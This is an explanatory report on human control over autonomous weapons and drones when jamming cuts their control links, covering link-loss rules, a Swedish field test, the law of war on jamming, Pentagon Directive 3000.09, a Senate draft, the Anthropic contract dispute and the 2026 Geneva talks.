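Designers can also build a pause into software without having a person judge every shot. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that largely reversed within the hour. American stock exchanges then expanded the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. A weapon could similarly stop after one shot and wait for orders. People, however, can escalate out of fear or pride, and the crew of the Vincennes fired during a clash with Iranian gunboats.

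The argument is strong for a tense border, where the first shot could start a war. It is much weaker in Ukraine, where both sides already launch thousands of drones and one more strike is unlikely to change either government's plans. It also supports requiring a human decision before the first shot more strongly than before every later one.

### The moral objection

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the software never made a mistake. They believe killing is so serious that a person should have to consider it and be able to refuse. Software that matches a person to a pattern can't feel reluctance or show mercy, so on this view, letting it decide to kill treats the victim as an object to be sorted.

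*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*).

Many people seem to share the intuition that a human should decide. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military moral decisions, found that participants often questioned a robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly. Holbrook's participants, however, had to answer a question of fact, and when a robot giving random answers disagreed with them, they followed it most of the time. People may be less willing to defer to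 a robot on moral questions than on what they see, or they may describe themselves as more independent than they are.

The moral objection is hardest to defend if software would kill fewer civilians. Suppose pilots wrongly killed 10 civilians in every 100 strikes and software wrongly killed 5. Insisting on pilots would then mean five more civilian deaths per 100 strikes, and the victims' families would find little comfort in knowing that a person had made the mistake. The comparison is hypothetical for now, because nobody has shown that software does better in real towns. But someone who holds the moral objection firmly has to say whether they would accept those extra deaths, and how many they would accept.

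Critics also point out that artillery has always killed people whom the gunners never saw. Defenders of a human decision can answer that the gunners at least chose the place and the moment, but so does a crew that sends a drone to search one field for ten minutes. Their argument is more persuasive against a drone that roams a district for hours. Someone hurriedly clicking on a list of names also seems unlikely to give the victim the consideration that these defenders call for.

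### Strikes on people and defence against drones

The case for having a human approve each shot is weakest when the target is an incoming drone, because hesitation may get people on the ground killed and a mistaken shot usually won't. If 150 drones attacked and the reviewer wrongly rejected a third of them, as reviewers in the face study did with true matches, 50 would get through.

Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that large missile attacks require a high level of automation. He warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, though Hawley notes that, luckily, no more came.

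But missile defences shot down the Tornado and the F-18, so the exception can't cover everything that flies. It is safest where crewed aircraft stay away or look very different from the target. A fast jet is easy to tell from a small quadcopter by its size and speed, but a light aircraft is harder to tell from a Shahed. This matters in Ukraine, where crews in helicopters and propeller aircraft also hunt Shaheds.

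Ground targets are harder to divide into people and objects. A truck is an object, but it has a driver. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia may have been targeting a propane tank. A rule that covered only weapons aimed at people would miss both cases, so the reasons for a human decision apply to most ground targets wherever civilians may be nearby.

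## Keeping human control when the link is cut

When the enemy jams an attack drone's control link in flight, nobody can approve or stop the strike any more. The only human control left is what people decided before the jamming, including the instructions they loaded before take-off. Those instructions can make the drone abandon the mission, finish an attack that a person has already approved, look for a target within limits, or look for one anywhere.

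### One minute without a pilot

A pilot marks an army truck parked beside a road, and the drone then loses its link 1.8 km from it. A 10-watt jammer beside the truck could break a frequency-hopping link at about that distance if the operator were 5 km from the drone. At 30 metres per second, the drone will reach the truck when the scene the pilot approved is a minute old.

Twenty seconds after the link fails, a family car pulls up alongside the target. At 50 km/h, it would have driven about 280 metres since the link failed, so it may have been hidden behind houses when the pilot last had a picture. With a working link, the pilot would have 40 seconds to notice the car and cancel the strike.

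| Rule when the link fails | What a person has decided | What can change afterwards | What the enemy gains by jamming | What happens to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | To attack this truck while the pilot can still cancel | Little, because the attack ends | The truck survives | The drone turns away |
| Continue to a marked target | To attack this truck | Civilians arrive, or the tracking slips | No protection for the truck | The drone hits the truck beside it |
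| Search within limits | The area, the time and the class of target | Who and what is in the area | Little, unless spoofing moves the area | The drone may hit the truck, or mistake the car for a target |
| Search freely | To launch the drone | Almost everything | Almost nothing | The drone may hit the truck, the car or something kilometres away |

### Giving up the attack

Aborting is the only rule that reliably spares the people in the car, but it also lets any jammer that can break the link protect the truck. Many American drones haven't been able to perform under Russian jamming in Ukraine, according to Fortune (2025). An army that always aborts would give up much of what it gained by adding terminal guidance.

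Whether aborting is worth the lost hits depends on the place. In an invented example, jamming breaks the link in 60 of 100 attacks after the pilot has marked a target, and drones that continue hit 75% of the time. Aborting those 60 attacks would give up 45 hits. On a nearly deserted road, where a civilian might turn up in the last minute of one attack in 100, fewer than one of those 45 hits would endanger a new arrival. In a busy town, where that might happen in one attack in five, nine would. A single rule for every mission would therefore probably be a mistake.

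The software also has to distinguish a lost link from a brief dropout, which is common, especially when a drone descends behind trees. If the software waits two seconds before aborting, the drone flies another 60 metres, so losing the link in the last 60 metres won't stop the strike. A shorter wait would cancel more attacks because of brief dropouts. After aborting, the drone needs somewhere to take its explosive charge, such as an empty field chosen before launch.

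A compromise is to let the drone continue only briefly without a link. A ten-second limit would let the drone in the example fly its last 300 metres without one, a distance about equal to the range of Russia's portable jammers. It would still have to abort in this case, because it lost its link a minute from the truck.

Unarmed drones don't need such a strict rule. Fortune reports that Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified over 200 Russian targets, by the company's count. If a V-BAT keeps flying without a link, it may get lost or report a wrong position, but a person still has to decide whether to attack.

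### Continuing to a marked target

Ukraine and Russia already use drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. The AI Incident Database describes a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, attacking a building in Borysivka after Russian jammers had stopped earlier drones. He used a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A second man checked the drone's picture and a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch that released the drone from his control, and it lost signal on the way down. Russia's Tyuvik works similarly, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and its developers announced serial production in May 2025.

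Lipa's crew decided carefully, but once the signal was lost, nobody could have responded to anything that happened at the building. A building at least stays in place, whereas a truck can drive behind a barn, and the drone may see two similar trucks when the truck comes out the other side.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an article by a Swedish maker of onboard software, describes one way to handle losing sight of the target. The drone stores the target's last seen position, flies there and resumes the chase once it detects the target again. Scaleout says the stored position was accurate to within one or two metres in its field tests. But a truck driving at 60 km/h could be 170 metres away after ten seconds out of sight, and the drone might pick up a different truck. Under a strict marked-target rule, the drone should therefore abort if it loses sight of the target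 for more than a moment, because otherwise the software is choosing a target again.

Software could also protect the car without recognising it as civilian. It could compare the scene with the last picture the pilot approved and abort if anything new had come within, say, 20 metres of the truck. A second army truck would also trigger the abort, and the enemy could exploit the check by driving vehicles past anything it wanted to protect, though that would be harder than switching on a jammer. Scaleout describes ranking and chasing targets, but not this kind of check.

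The rule works best when the target and its surroundings are unlikely to change. In Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation of June 2025, drones launched from inside Russia attacked aircraft on military airfields. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) cites CSIS's view that AI tools probably helped train the drones' software, which could guide them to their targets if they lost contact with the operator. The rule suits such targets because parked bombers seldom move within a minute and few civilians come near them.

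An approved target can also be out of date before take-off, and even a perfect link may not fix that. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on old data that people had fed into the Pentagon's Maven system. Matviyuk, who works on semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine but had no inside knowledge of the strike, thought the weapon had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given. If he and the officials are right, the weapon hit the target people had given it, but that target was based on data already out of date at launch.

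### Searching within limits

In a limited search, people approve a box on a map, a time limit and a description of the target. Soldiers are already practising giving such orders. In a June 2026 exercise on Salisbury Plain in England, Australian, American and British soldiers sent drones to a location, where software divided up the sector and picked out targets, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Firstpost reports that the three Ukrainian drones that reportedly coordinated the timing of their strike with one another had also been given a target zone.

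The protection the limits give depends largely on how many civilians pass through the box while the drone is searching. If six civilian cars an hour use a track, the drone will encounter one on average in a ten-minute search. Software that wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles as targets would make a mistake in about one search out of 50. In a two-hour search of a district with ten such tracks, the drone would encounter 120 cars and wrongly flag two or three. It can hit only one of them, but it is likely to flag a civilian car unless it finds a real target first.

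Electronic warfare can also undermine limits on where a drone may search. Spoofing that shifts a drone's calculated position by 2 km also shifts its search area by 2 km, perhaps into a village. Jamming satellite navigation is less dangerous at first. But if the drone has only its motion sensors to navigate by, a steady accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² puts its calculated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. An area limit is therefore only as accurate as the drone's navigation, and a drone that can no longer determine its position should stop searching.

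The time limit is much more reliable, because it needs only a clock. The limit on target class is probably the weakest of the three, because it depends on recognition software that makes mistakes and that decoys can fool. The software may also change. Scaleout's system lets units retrain their models on what their own drones have seen and share the updates, and Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) says the aim is to adapt from desert to city within a day. That could reduce errors, but a commander who approved "armoured vehicles" in the morning may be using different software by the afternoon. Lundgren and Wood argue that weapons that rewrite themselves in real time almost certainly can't be tested properly. Updates between flights are easier to test, but someone has to take the time to do it.

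If no limits are set, only the battery restricts how far the drone can fly. At 30 metres per second, ten minutes of remaining power would take it up to 18 km in any direction, a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres that could include its own side's troops. Even a ruthless commander therefore has a reason to restrict the drone to a set area. The drones in the unconfirmed test near Chasiv Yar seem to have been restricted to an area but not to a class of target. They reportedly cut their own link, so jamming did not force their crew to give up control. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that flying without a constant link was already fairly common in Ukraine.

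### The Swedish test

A Swedish test from January 2026 is a better-documented case of a limited search. It attracted attention only in September, when *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported it. Scaleout ran the software on a BAE Systems ALMA drone. Scaleout grew out of Uppsala University and had 15 employees in 2025, when it joined NATO's innovation accelerator (Uppsala University, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025).

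The Ukrainian site InternetUA, which summarises Amir's article, describes a flight over a snow-covered range. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People had drawn the map it used, set the mission and its limits, and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but never intervened.

The software therefore chose the particular vehicle, while people decided where it could search and what would count as valuable. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this made the drone an autonomous weapon, and the pilot on standby made it an operator-supervised one.

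The link stayed up throughout, so the test didn't show what the drone would do under jamming. The pilot also didn't try to stop it. Judging by its design, the drone probably would have finished the attack without a link, since it chose the target and steered on board. The published accounts don't mention civilian vehicles, decoys or failed attempts, and one hit on a test range can't give an error rate. Pixel Magazine describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed an 89% probability for a military vehicle before the drone fired automatically. Such scores often don't match real error rates, but if this one did, about one in nine such identifications would be wrong.

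Scaleout's article, published in February, describes a demonstration at Karlskoga in −18 °C with a different drone and different targets, so it may be about another flight. It reports that heavy fog made recognition harder, but not how often the software was wrong. It describes the drone as flying without GPS, yet lists GPS drift among the sources of error. If the drone used satellite navigation, a spoofer might have been able to move its search area.

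The software could also switch to a more valuable target in mid-flight without human approval. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the operator sets the area and the purpose, and the drones recommend the safest opportunity to attack. When the link is cut, the operator can't receive those recommendations, so the drones would need a separate rule for what to do next.

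### Why a stop command may not arrive

A human on the loop normally sends the stop command over the control link, so the jamming that makes autonomous drones attractive also blocks that command. A person may be able to stop a drone in a test without jamming but lose that ability within seconds of the drone reaching the front.

The effect of jamming depends on what the software does when the drone loses contact. If the drone can attack unless it receives a stop command, jamming keeps a human from stopping it. If it can attack only while it keeps receiving permission, the attack ends when the signal is jammed, just as under the abort rule. No software setting can let a drone attack despite jamming and also guarantee that someone can stop it by radio. When a British consortium showed an eight-drone swarm in April 2026, Janes reported that AI would control the swarm in a real operation but humans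 would decide on any lethal force. To keep that decision with humans under jamming, the drones would have to hold their fire whenever they lost contact.

A separate radio link for a stop command could help a little. Live video may need 5 million bits per second, while a stop command might need only 50. A transmitter of the same power can put 100,000 times as much energy into each bit of the command, so in principle the command can get through 100,000 times as much jamming. The command would also need a secret code, or the enemy could send it.

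But a pilot whose screen has gone blank doesn't know that a car has arrived, so they have no reason to send the stop command. A robust stop link is more useful when the pilot gets news from elsewhere, such as word of a ceasefire or a report from a second drone that can still see the road.

### Weapons next to their operators

A gun or microwave weapon that defends a base mostly avoids this problem, because the stop command can travel along a few metres of cable, which a radio jammer doesn't normally block. The crew can cut the power if the software fails, and they can often see or hear what the weapon is shooting at. The weapon also can't move itself, so its position and range limit the area it can hit until someone moves it.

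A cable can deliver the command, but an operator still has to realise within a few seconds that the switch is needed. The Patriot batteries had crews too, and *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from the US defence research centre DSIAC, warns that people become less alert as automation seems more reliable.

Interceptor drones lose the advantage once they leave the ground. Kokhanovskyy, the developer behind the Chasiv Yar claim, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If that step comes before launch, the approval can go through a cable. If it comes after launch, a Shahed carrying a jammer might block the approval. The battery's designers would then have to choose between letting the Shahed through and letting the interceptor attack without approval. Attacking without approval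 is easier to accept against a Shahed than against a truck, as long as no crewed aircraft are nearby.

### Fibre and relays

An army can also try to keep the link. Andreas Hellander, the head of Scaleout, instead favours "designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection*). That is sensible advice for navigation and for sharing data, which a drone can do later. It is less helpful for approving a strike, because the approval must arrive before the strike.

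With an optical fibre, the pilot in the example would see the car stop beside the truck and could turn the drone away until about the last second. Nothing else gives a pilot such dependable control under jamming. However, the fibre makes the drone heavier, shortens its range and can snag.

A relay drone can carry signals over a hill without the attack drone having to carry fibre. It also brings the transmitter closer, which makes the link harder to jam. If a relay with the same 1-watt power waits 1.8 km from the truck, where it can only just receive the operator's signal, the attack drone can receive commands until it is about 460 metres from the jammer. It then flies without commands for 15 seconds instead of 60. The pilot would have about 25 seconds to see the car and cancel the strike if the video also gets through. It may not, because video is easier to jam and reaches the relay from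 the same direction as the jamming.

The relay is also a target. It has to stay high enough for a clear view of both ends, which exposes it to interceptors and to jammers farther away. One relay can serve several drones, but if the enemy shoots it down, they may all lose contact, whereas a broken fibre normally affects only one drone. Satellite links such as Starlink avoid the hills and reach much farther, but Russia built the Volna to jam them.

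The two methods could work together, with a fibre carrying commands to the relay and radio carrying them from there to the attack drone. The relay could then fly closer to the truck, since jamming couldn't cut it off from the operator. If it stayed 500 metres behind the attack drone, the radio link would last until the attack drone was about 180 metres from the jammer, or six seconds before impact.

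Crews need a rule for when the link fails, even with fibre. If the fibre snags on a power line and breaks when the drone is 300 metres from the truck, the drone has ten seconds left to fly and the operator can no longer redirect it to avoid a nearby car.

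## What law and policy require

When a jammed drone kills civilians, a legal analysis has to cover both the side that launched it and the side that jammed it. Jamming can fall under the same rules as bombing, even when a city's defenders do it, though most public debate is about the launching side and its software.

### When jamming counts as an attack

In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Ghent University researcher Maxime Nijs considers a hypothetical case. State Beta launches several GPS-guided attack drones at State Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams GPS over a wide area, hoping to make at least some of them miss. One veers off, hits a nearby apartment building and kills several civilians.

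Nijs thinks Beta hasn't broken the ban on attacking civilians. Beta aimed at a headquarters, and on his reading, whether an attack breaks the ban depends on what the attacker knew and intended beforehand, not on where the weapon lands. Some scholars disagree.

Alpha's case is harder. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Lawyers look at the effects more than the equipment, so an operation counts as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill, injure or cause physical damage. Jamming a television broadcast does none of these, but jamming attack drones will probably make some crash, so Nijs concludes that Alpha carried out an attack.

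Alpha's duties before jamming depend on whether the jamming counts as an attack. If it does, Alpha must weigh the civilian harm it expects against the military advantage of stopping the drones, and refrain if the harm would be excessive. It may also have to use guns or a directed-energy weapon instead, if they are available and would endanger fewer civilians. If the jamming isn't an attack, Alpha has lighter duties, mainly to take constant care to spare civilians.

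The legal scholar Boothby, whose work Nijs discusses, takes the opposite view of what he calls parrying operations. He argues that a defender who knocks a weapon off course without choosing where it lands has only redirected the enemy's violence and hasn't directed force at anyone. Nijs replies that the definition depends on foreseeable harm. A defender who jams armed drones over a city can foresee deaths even without controlling where the drones fall.

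Nijs follows the treaty's wording more closely, since the definition expressly includes defence. His reading works less well when the jammer is protecting homes, because the test compares civilian harm with military advantage, and a jammer that shields a block of flats mainly saves civilians. Disabling enemy weapons is a military advantage too, but it seems odd to leave the people in the flats out of the calculation. Boothby's approach avoids this problem but places very few obligations on a defender who jams carelessly.

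Even if Alpha's jamming was an attack, it wasn't necessarily unlawful. Alpha aimed at the drones, which are military targets, so the deaths in the apartment building were incidental. Whether such jamming is lawful depends largely on what the drones are flying over. Suppose it sends six drones astray. Over farmland, where perhaps one stray drone in 50 hits a house, Alpha should expect about 0.1 houses to be hit. Over a city centre, where one in two might hit a home, it should expect three. The military advantage is the same in both places, so the jamming could be lawful over farmland but unlawful over the city.

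Commanders often don't know whether an incoming drone has backup navigation. Nijs argues that this makes the advantage of jamming less certain, so the law permits less civilian harm. But jamming won't send a drone off course if its backup navigation works, so the expected harm is also lower.

If Beskrestnov is right that the jamming domes over Kyiv scattered the drones that killed nine people on 2 December, Nijs's approach would have required Ukraine to consider such deaths before switching the domes on. The jamming could still have been lawful, because it would be unlawful only if the expected harm was excessive, and undisturbed drones might have killed more people.

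Spoofing can give the defender more control and therefore more responsibility. If Alpha fed the drones a false position to steer them into civilian buildings in Beta, it would plainly violate the ban on attacking civilians. A defender that can steer them into an empty field arguably should.

### What the launching side owes

Beta must also account for jamming. If it knows or should know about Alpha's jammers, it must expect fewer hits on the headquarters, and a strike that is less likely to succeed justifies less harm to civilians.

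Nijs doesn't think Beta must count the civilians whom Alpha's jamming endangers. He treats that harm as part of Alpha's own attack, as he would harm from falling debris if Alpha had shot the drones down. This is the most troubling part of his argument, because Beta could send drones over a city it knows to be jammed and ignore the harm they might do if they go astray.

The duty of constant care partly closes this gap. Articles of War explains that it may oblige Beta to make its weapons robust against known interference, for example by adding a second means of navigation. If Beta knows about the jamming and does nothing, its attacks might count as indiscriminate. Armies therefore have a legal as well as a military reason to let drones navigate by themselves, but this argument doesn't extend to letting them choose targets.

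Nijs is writing about navigation, but similar reasoning applies to a lost control link. The protocol requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once the link is cut, the pilot can't learn either of these things. Artillery shells have always had this problem, and the law doesn't ban them for it but expects the people who fire them to consider beforehand what they are likely to hit. Sending a drone at a marked truck on an empty road would usually pass that test, even if the link fails a minute before impact, but sending one to search a town for ten minutes on market day probably wouldn't.

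### Human judgment in American policy

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but American policy doesn't require a human in the loop.

People can exercise this judgment well before the weapon finds its target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires where communications don't work, after a commander has authorised the use of force. The missile then searches for a target with its own recognition software, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, counts both the commander's authorisation and the pilot's launch as human judgment, although neither person may have seen the aircraft that the missile hits.

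Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that somebody had to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In 2026, a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". American units may well keep a human in the loop, but the directive doesn't require them to.

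The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States explained that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what is appropriate or who decides. The group also notes that the 2023 revision deleted several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

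Jamming can't undo a judgment made before launch, but it ends control if control means being able to step in during the attack. Horowitz says the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

### Reviews and exemptions

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check that it can work against an enemy who takes countermeasures, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that trained operators can understand its controls. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. An army that retrained its drones' software between flights could find it hard to comply with this rule.

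The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and place. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, which limited only time. A jammed drone can't get further input, so it could carry on within its limits but would have to stop when it reached them.

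| Exempt from the senior reviews | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A drone that finishes its attack on a truck the pilot marked |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks by equipment | A gun that picks out incoming drones |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment | The same gun on an uncrewed boat |
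| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Probably a jammer that picks its own targets |

The last exemption is hard to reconcile with Nijs's argument. A jammer that works by itself over a city may count as non-lethal under the directive and still carry out attacks under the law of war, because the drones it diverts can kill people.

The 2023 revision also weakened a safeguard against jamming. Under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon could skip the senior reviews only if people were with it, where they could shut it down by hand. Scharre points out that networked defences no longer have to meet that condition. Somebody may now supervise a base's guns from elsewhere, possibly over a link that an enemy can jam.

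The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to tell how much effect the reviews have in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through a review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), another spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

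Horowitz and Human Rights Watch agree that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Horowitz considers this sensible, arguing that a weapon should be allowed if it works as intended and troops can use it lawfully. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, even if they perform well in tests.

### The revision due in September 2026

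The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its rules. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, although it published both earlier versions.

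The memorandum gives little guidance on how much human involvement the new version should require. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It also calls for them to be robust enough to keep performing outside their intended conditions. These aims can conflict under jamming, because a drone can keep performing and complete its attack while nobody can correct it.

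A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks a rapid rewrite would pose to American troops and allies. According to the summary on his U.S. Senate website, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied enemies who might cause an incident with an autonomous weapon to make allies withdraw bases or overflight rights. An enemy could cause such an incident by using spoofing to shift a drone's search area into an allied village.

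CSIS wants the revision to cover targeting software as well as drones. Suppose a program in a command post compares sensor reports, selects a truck as a target and sends a drone to strike it without human approval. The drone only flies to the coordinates it receives, while the program chooses the target and orders the strike. CSIS would class the program as an autonomous weapon system, which would put it under the same testing and approval rules.

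The proposal is sound for software that acts without approval. The directive arguably covers the example already, since no person selected the truck, but people tend to apply it only to the aircraft. CSIS goes further and suggests covering any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that only ranks reports for an analyst, and senior officials can't review every such program twice.

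Meanwhile, preparations to use more autonomous weapons continue. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters that would start operating by 1 October 2027.

### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would write the requirement for human judgment and the existing review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In practice, the draft's standard for human judgment would require that operators be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its attack, and that a fail-safe allow manual control.

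No radio-controlled drone can meet those conditions throughout a jammed flight. The draft would change little if a stop command only has to work when the link works, but if the command has to work until impact, the draft would rule out most weapons that fly through jamming, including those with ordinary terminal guidance. The committee probably didn't intend that, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

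The draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its target. A jammed one-way attack drone would usually destroy those records along with itself. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft's firmest provision would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

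The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate provisions would become law.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also restrict military use through its contracts. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

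The Pentagon holds that the law, not suppliers, should set the limits on how it uses a model. The White House extended this position in June with a memorandum that directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Anthropic held that its contracts should continue to prohibit the two uses, even if they were lawful.

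The disagreement over weapons matters because American law and policy don't ban autonomous weapons as such. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore allows a fully autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews. Anthropic's terms would have added a limit that neither Congress nor the Pentagon had adopted. The Pentagon can fairly ask why a company should decide this for an elected government, and a supplier able to withdraw a system in the middle of a war is a military risk. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a product fails, and a general promise to obey the law gives a commander no information about how often a model misidentifies a target.

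The dispute has little direct effect on a jammed drone, because Claude runs in data centres and a drone with no link couldn't use it. The outcome matters more for the targeting software that CSIS wants the directive to cover.

### The Geneva decision

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, its members agreed to have a group of government experts draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding until the drafting is finished, JURIST reports.

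The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. These governments argue that the existing laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions. Switzerland's ambassador, who chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

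Three days before the decision, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Afterwards, the ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. No state could veto it, but the United States and Russia probably wouldn't join, and a treaty doesn't bind states that stay out. The drafting group may still produce something useful, because even a voluntary text could specify what a weapon should do when it loses contact. But the United States and Russia would have to agree to that text.

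### Ukraine and China

Ukraine reportedly bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials may loosen the ban. It allows terminal guidance after a pilot has chosen the target. It is less clear whether the ban covers a drone that selects a truck by itself and kills the driver.

China's working papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022 described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, hardly any existing drone would count as unacceptable. Operators can't stop the later V2U by radio, for example, but nobody has reported that it learns new behaviour in flight.

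### Which rules would stop a drone that has lost its link

What law and policy require depends mostly on whether a person has already chosen the target. The table compares a drone that continues to a truck a person has marked with one that searches an area for any military truck.

| Rule | Status | Continues to a marked truck | Searches for a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | In force | Allowed if the crew had good reason to expect the attack to stay lawful | No general ban, but unlawful where the drone can't tell trucks from civilian vehicles |
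| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy since 2023 | Allowed without senior review if the drone has no autonomous mode | Allowed within limits of time and area, after two senior reviews or a waiver |
| Senate committee's draft | Not law as of the summer of 2026 | Unclear, because nobody can intervene | Unclear for the same reason |
| Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty | Proposal | Probably allowed if marking the truck counts as meaningful control | Forbidden without meaningful control, or if the drone targets people |
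| Ukraine's reported ban | Possibly under revision | Probably allowed | Forbidden against people, unclear for a truck with a driver |
| China's description of unacceptable weapons | Negotiating position | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Under the directive, a drone has an autonomous mode if it switches from targeting a marked truck to targeting any military truck when its link fails. It therefore needs the senior reviews, even if it seldom uses that mode.

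None of these rules clearly requires a drone that has lost its link to turn away if a family car then pulls up beside the marked truck. For strikes in towns, a commander could order crews to use only drones that abort when they lose contact, and lift the order for open country. Armies rarely publish such orders, so the strictest limits on these drones may not be public.
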